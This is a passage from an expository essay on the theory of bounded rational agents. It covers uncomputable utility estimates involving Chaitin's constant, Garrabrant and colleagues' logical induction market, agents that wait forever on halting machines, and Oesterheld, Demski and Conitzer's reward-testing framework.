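where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. This number is *Chaitin's constant*, named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and it is uncomputable. The estimated utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so that is uncomputable too.

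A computer can approach Ω from below by running all the programs in turn and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of ℓ bits halts. If the total after a year is 0.6, the chance of a press is at least 0.6 and the estimated utility is at least 2. But many programs are still running, so the total might eventually reach 0.61 or 0.95.

Knowing the remaining error would reveal which programs halt. Suppose someone could guarantee that the current total is less than 1/1,024 below Ω. If a ten-bit program that is still running later halted, it would add 1/1,024 and take the total above Ω, so no such program can ever halt. A method that gave these guarantees for every precision would determine which programs of any length halt, and no such method exists.

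The correct estimate remains uncomputable however long the agent watches the button without seeing a press. If Ω_n is the total probability of the programs that halt within n steps, then after n rounds without a press, the chance of a later press is (Ω − Ω_n) / (1 − Ω_n). A computer can calculate Ω_n exactly, so if it could also compute this chance, it could recover Ω, which is uncomputable.

Kosoy's example shows that being able to simulate the world isn't enough to compute the value estimates, and that Demski's example worked because of the probabilities he chose. It doesn't rule out estimating the value of events, but in Kosoy's world any estimates a real agent uses will differ from the correct ones, so the agent needs another standard for good estimates. The averaging rule is too weak to be that standard, and it doesn't explain how the agent should change its estimates when it thinks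 for longer without observing anything new. Demski looks for a better standard in *logical induction*.

### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the results of calculations. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability then require an agent to be at least as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit.

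In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replace this requirement with one that a program can meet. They imagine a market where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the agent's probability for the statement, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

A *deductive process* gradually settles statements by publishing proofs. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. *Traders* buy and sell shares at the market's prices. A trader is a program whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

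The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit its prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible profits don't, counting every assignment of true and false consistent with what the deductive process has published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy a share every day, and once the proof appears, each further share brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The market has to raise the price to prevent this.

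It isn't obvious that suitable prices exist, because a statement can refer to its own price. A share in "this share costs less than 50 cents" is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. A program can use this fact to find daily prices that a growing collection of traders can't exploit, and they prove that this program is a logical inductor.

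### Learning from settled statements

The price of every statement converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time. The price converges to $1 if the deductive process eventually proves the statement, and to $0 if the process refutes it.

A much simpler program could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0 until a proof appears. With logical induction, the prices can become accurate before the proof appears. Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless list of theorems, but their proofs take longer and longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if finding its proof will take another thousand years. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking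 enough of the earlier ones.

When the market can't find a pattern, its prices come to match the frequency of outcomes. For example, if no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits that nobody has calculated yet. Once the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of that statement moves to $1 or $0.

Settled statements therefore serve the same purpose as finished games did for AlphaGo. They give exact scores for some estimates, and the market uses the same patterns to price statements that are still open.

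Logical inductors also have trouble when many statements share a result, as AlphaGo's first value network did with positions from the same game. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π determines whether every statement in a group is true or false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each group, but after a large group turns out to be true, the great majority of the statements so far are true, and the estimates look badly wrong. The estimates have a stronger guarantee of being unbiased when each statement is settled before the inductor has to estimate the next.

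### A machine that pays 2 if it halts

A commenter on Demski's post suggested a simpler payoff than the button. The agent is about to see the source code of a machine that is already running, and it gets a utility of 2 if the machine ever halts and 0 otherwise. This payoff is a *logically uncertain variable*, meaning its definition determines a single value, which the agent may not have worked out. The agent's estimate of the payoff is twice the probability it assigns to "this machine halts".

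Assuming that the deductive process uses true axioms and eventually publishes everything that follows from them, there are three cases: the machine halts, and running it for long enough proves that it does; it never halts, and the axioms prove this; or it never halts, and the axioms don't prove this.

| Machine | Price of "it halts" in the long run | Estimated utility in the long run | True utility |
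|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Never halts, and a proof exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never halts, and no proof exists | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Strictly between 0 and 2 | 0 |

A machine of the last kind might search for a contradiction in the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, it will search forever, but Kurt Gödel showed that axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency.

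The price in the last row can't fall to the correct value of zero, because a trader could exploit a market where it did. The trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. The deductive process never rules out that the machine halts, so each share might still be worth $1, and the trader's possible profit has no limit. The definition of exploitation counts possible profits, even though the trader never receives anything.

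The simple program from the first section prints 0 until the machine halts and 2 afterwards. It eventually gives the right answer for every machine, including those in the last row, which a logical inductor is guaranteed to get wrong forever.

The simple program does worse while it is still unknown whether a machine halts. Suppose an agent faces a long series of machines, 90% of which halt, and no efficient method can predict which ones. The deductive process eventually settles every case. The logical inductor's estimates for new machines approach 1.8, while the simple program values each machine at 0 until it halts. An agent deciding whether to pay 1 for the right to a machine's payoff would do much better with the logical inductor.

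Without a proof either way, only a statement's relation to other statements limits its price. If the agent can prove that two machines always do the same thing, the prices of the statements that they halt converge to the same number. Now suppose the deductive process proves that at least one of two statements is true but never settles which. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares in each for $5, knowing that together they are worth at least $10. This buying pushes the prices up until they total at least $1, but it doesn't determine either price.

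Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a limit on how close a statement's price can get to $0 or $1, and the limit is stronger for simpler statements. If the axioms can't refute a statement whose shortest description is κ bits long, the statement's long-run price is at least C·2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant that is the same for every statement. This keeps the agent from becoming too certain without a proof, but it doesn't bring the price closer to the truth.

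### Waiting forever

In Demski's original button example, logical induction works well enough. Waiting has no advantage, so any doubt the agent has about whether it will press later is a reason to press now. But Demski acknowledges that if waiting has a real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could procrastinate forever.

Suppose the agent can press button A at any time for a utility of 5. Button B is worth 10, but it unlocks only if a certain machine halts. Pressing neither is worth −10. The machine never halts, but no proof of this exists, and the price of "it halts" settles at 90 cents. Waiting for B then has an estimated utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the agent prefers waiting to pressing A. It makes the same choice every day and ends up with −10.

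For every number n, the agent learns that the machine hasn't halted within n steps, and the price of "it halts within n steps" falls to zero. But the agent can still give a high probability to the machine halting at some later time. No finite set of these observations contradicts that belief, so no trader can exploit it. Demski compares the belief to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but don't contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic. He considers such reasoning coherent but "necessarily fallible".

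The agent in this example waits because of a mistaken belief about a machine, but Demski's point also applies to beliefs about the agent's own behaviour. The agent might examine its decision-making as carefully as it can, conclude that it will probably stop procrastinating, and be wrong. Demski regards this as a real problem for anyone who builds such a system, and he doesn't claim that logical induction solves it.

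Even for statements that have proofs, the theorems don't guarantee that the agent's estimate will be accurate when it has to act. A market can set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because the criterion concerns long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing time inefficiently, and they have only weak bounds on how quickly its prices become accurate.

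Logical induction also assigns probabilities without choosing actions. An agent could choose the action with the highest estimated utility, but it may never find out that its estimate is wrong for an action it never takes. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, as AIQI does.

### Testing estimates against rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of probabilities. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never uses the reward that another option would have given.

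An agent has to meet two requirements. It must not *overestimate* its rewards in the long run, which means that the average of

estimate − reward

must not stay above zero by any fixed amount. An agent could easily meet this requirement alone by always estimating 0, so the other requirement concerns *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a certain reward for it. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to follow its recommendation again and again. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

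Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a guaranteed payment x, which changes each time, and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The payment always delivers x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they pay 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49.

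The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must also receive that much on average. To do so, it must nearly always take the payment when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent thus chooses sensibly without ever calculating the digit or assigning it an explicit probability.

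They also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its budget. The highest bid determines the agent's choice and estimate. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. If it bids 0.9 for an option that yields 0.5, it loses 0.4, so a hypothesis that keeps overestimating rewards soon runs out of money. Small allowances let every hypothesis bid again later. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time.

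Oesterheld and colleagues' agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. It can also handle a choice where the payoff depends on its own program. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs and always chose the higher one would face a contradiction, much like the one in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns only from the payoffs it receives. B pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it, while a hypothesis that recommends A and estimates its payoff at 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to choose A nearly every time.

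The theory relies on rewards that someone can give. It is easy to give a reward of 1 if a machine halts within a million steps and 0 otherwise. If the reward is for halting at any time, people may never be able to tell that the agent should receive 0. The agent can learn to estimate the first kind of reward, but for the second it needs someone who can already tell whether the machine halts.

By design, the agent also tries to maximise only the reward for the current decision. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.6 each day, pressing the button gives 0.5, and the penalty for never pressing is not part of any day's reward. An agent that always waited and estimated its daily reward as 0.6 would be perfectly accurate, but it would never learn about the penalty.

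Yet an agent that considers every simple hypothesis would eventually press the button. One of these hypotheses recommends pressing, with an estimated payoff of 0.9. That is more than the agent's usual estimate, so the agent has to test it. The test happens to achieve the goal of pressing the button some day, but it would cause permanent failure if the goal were never to press it.
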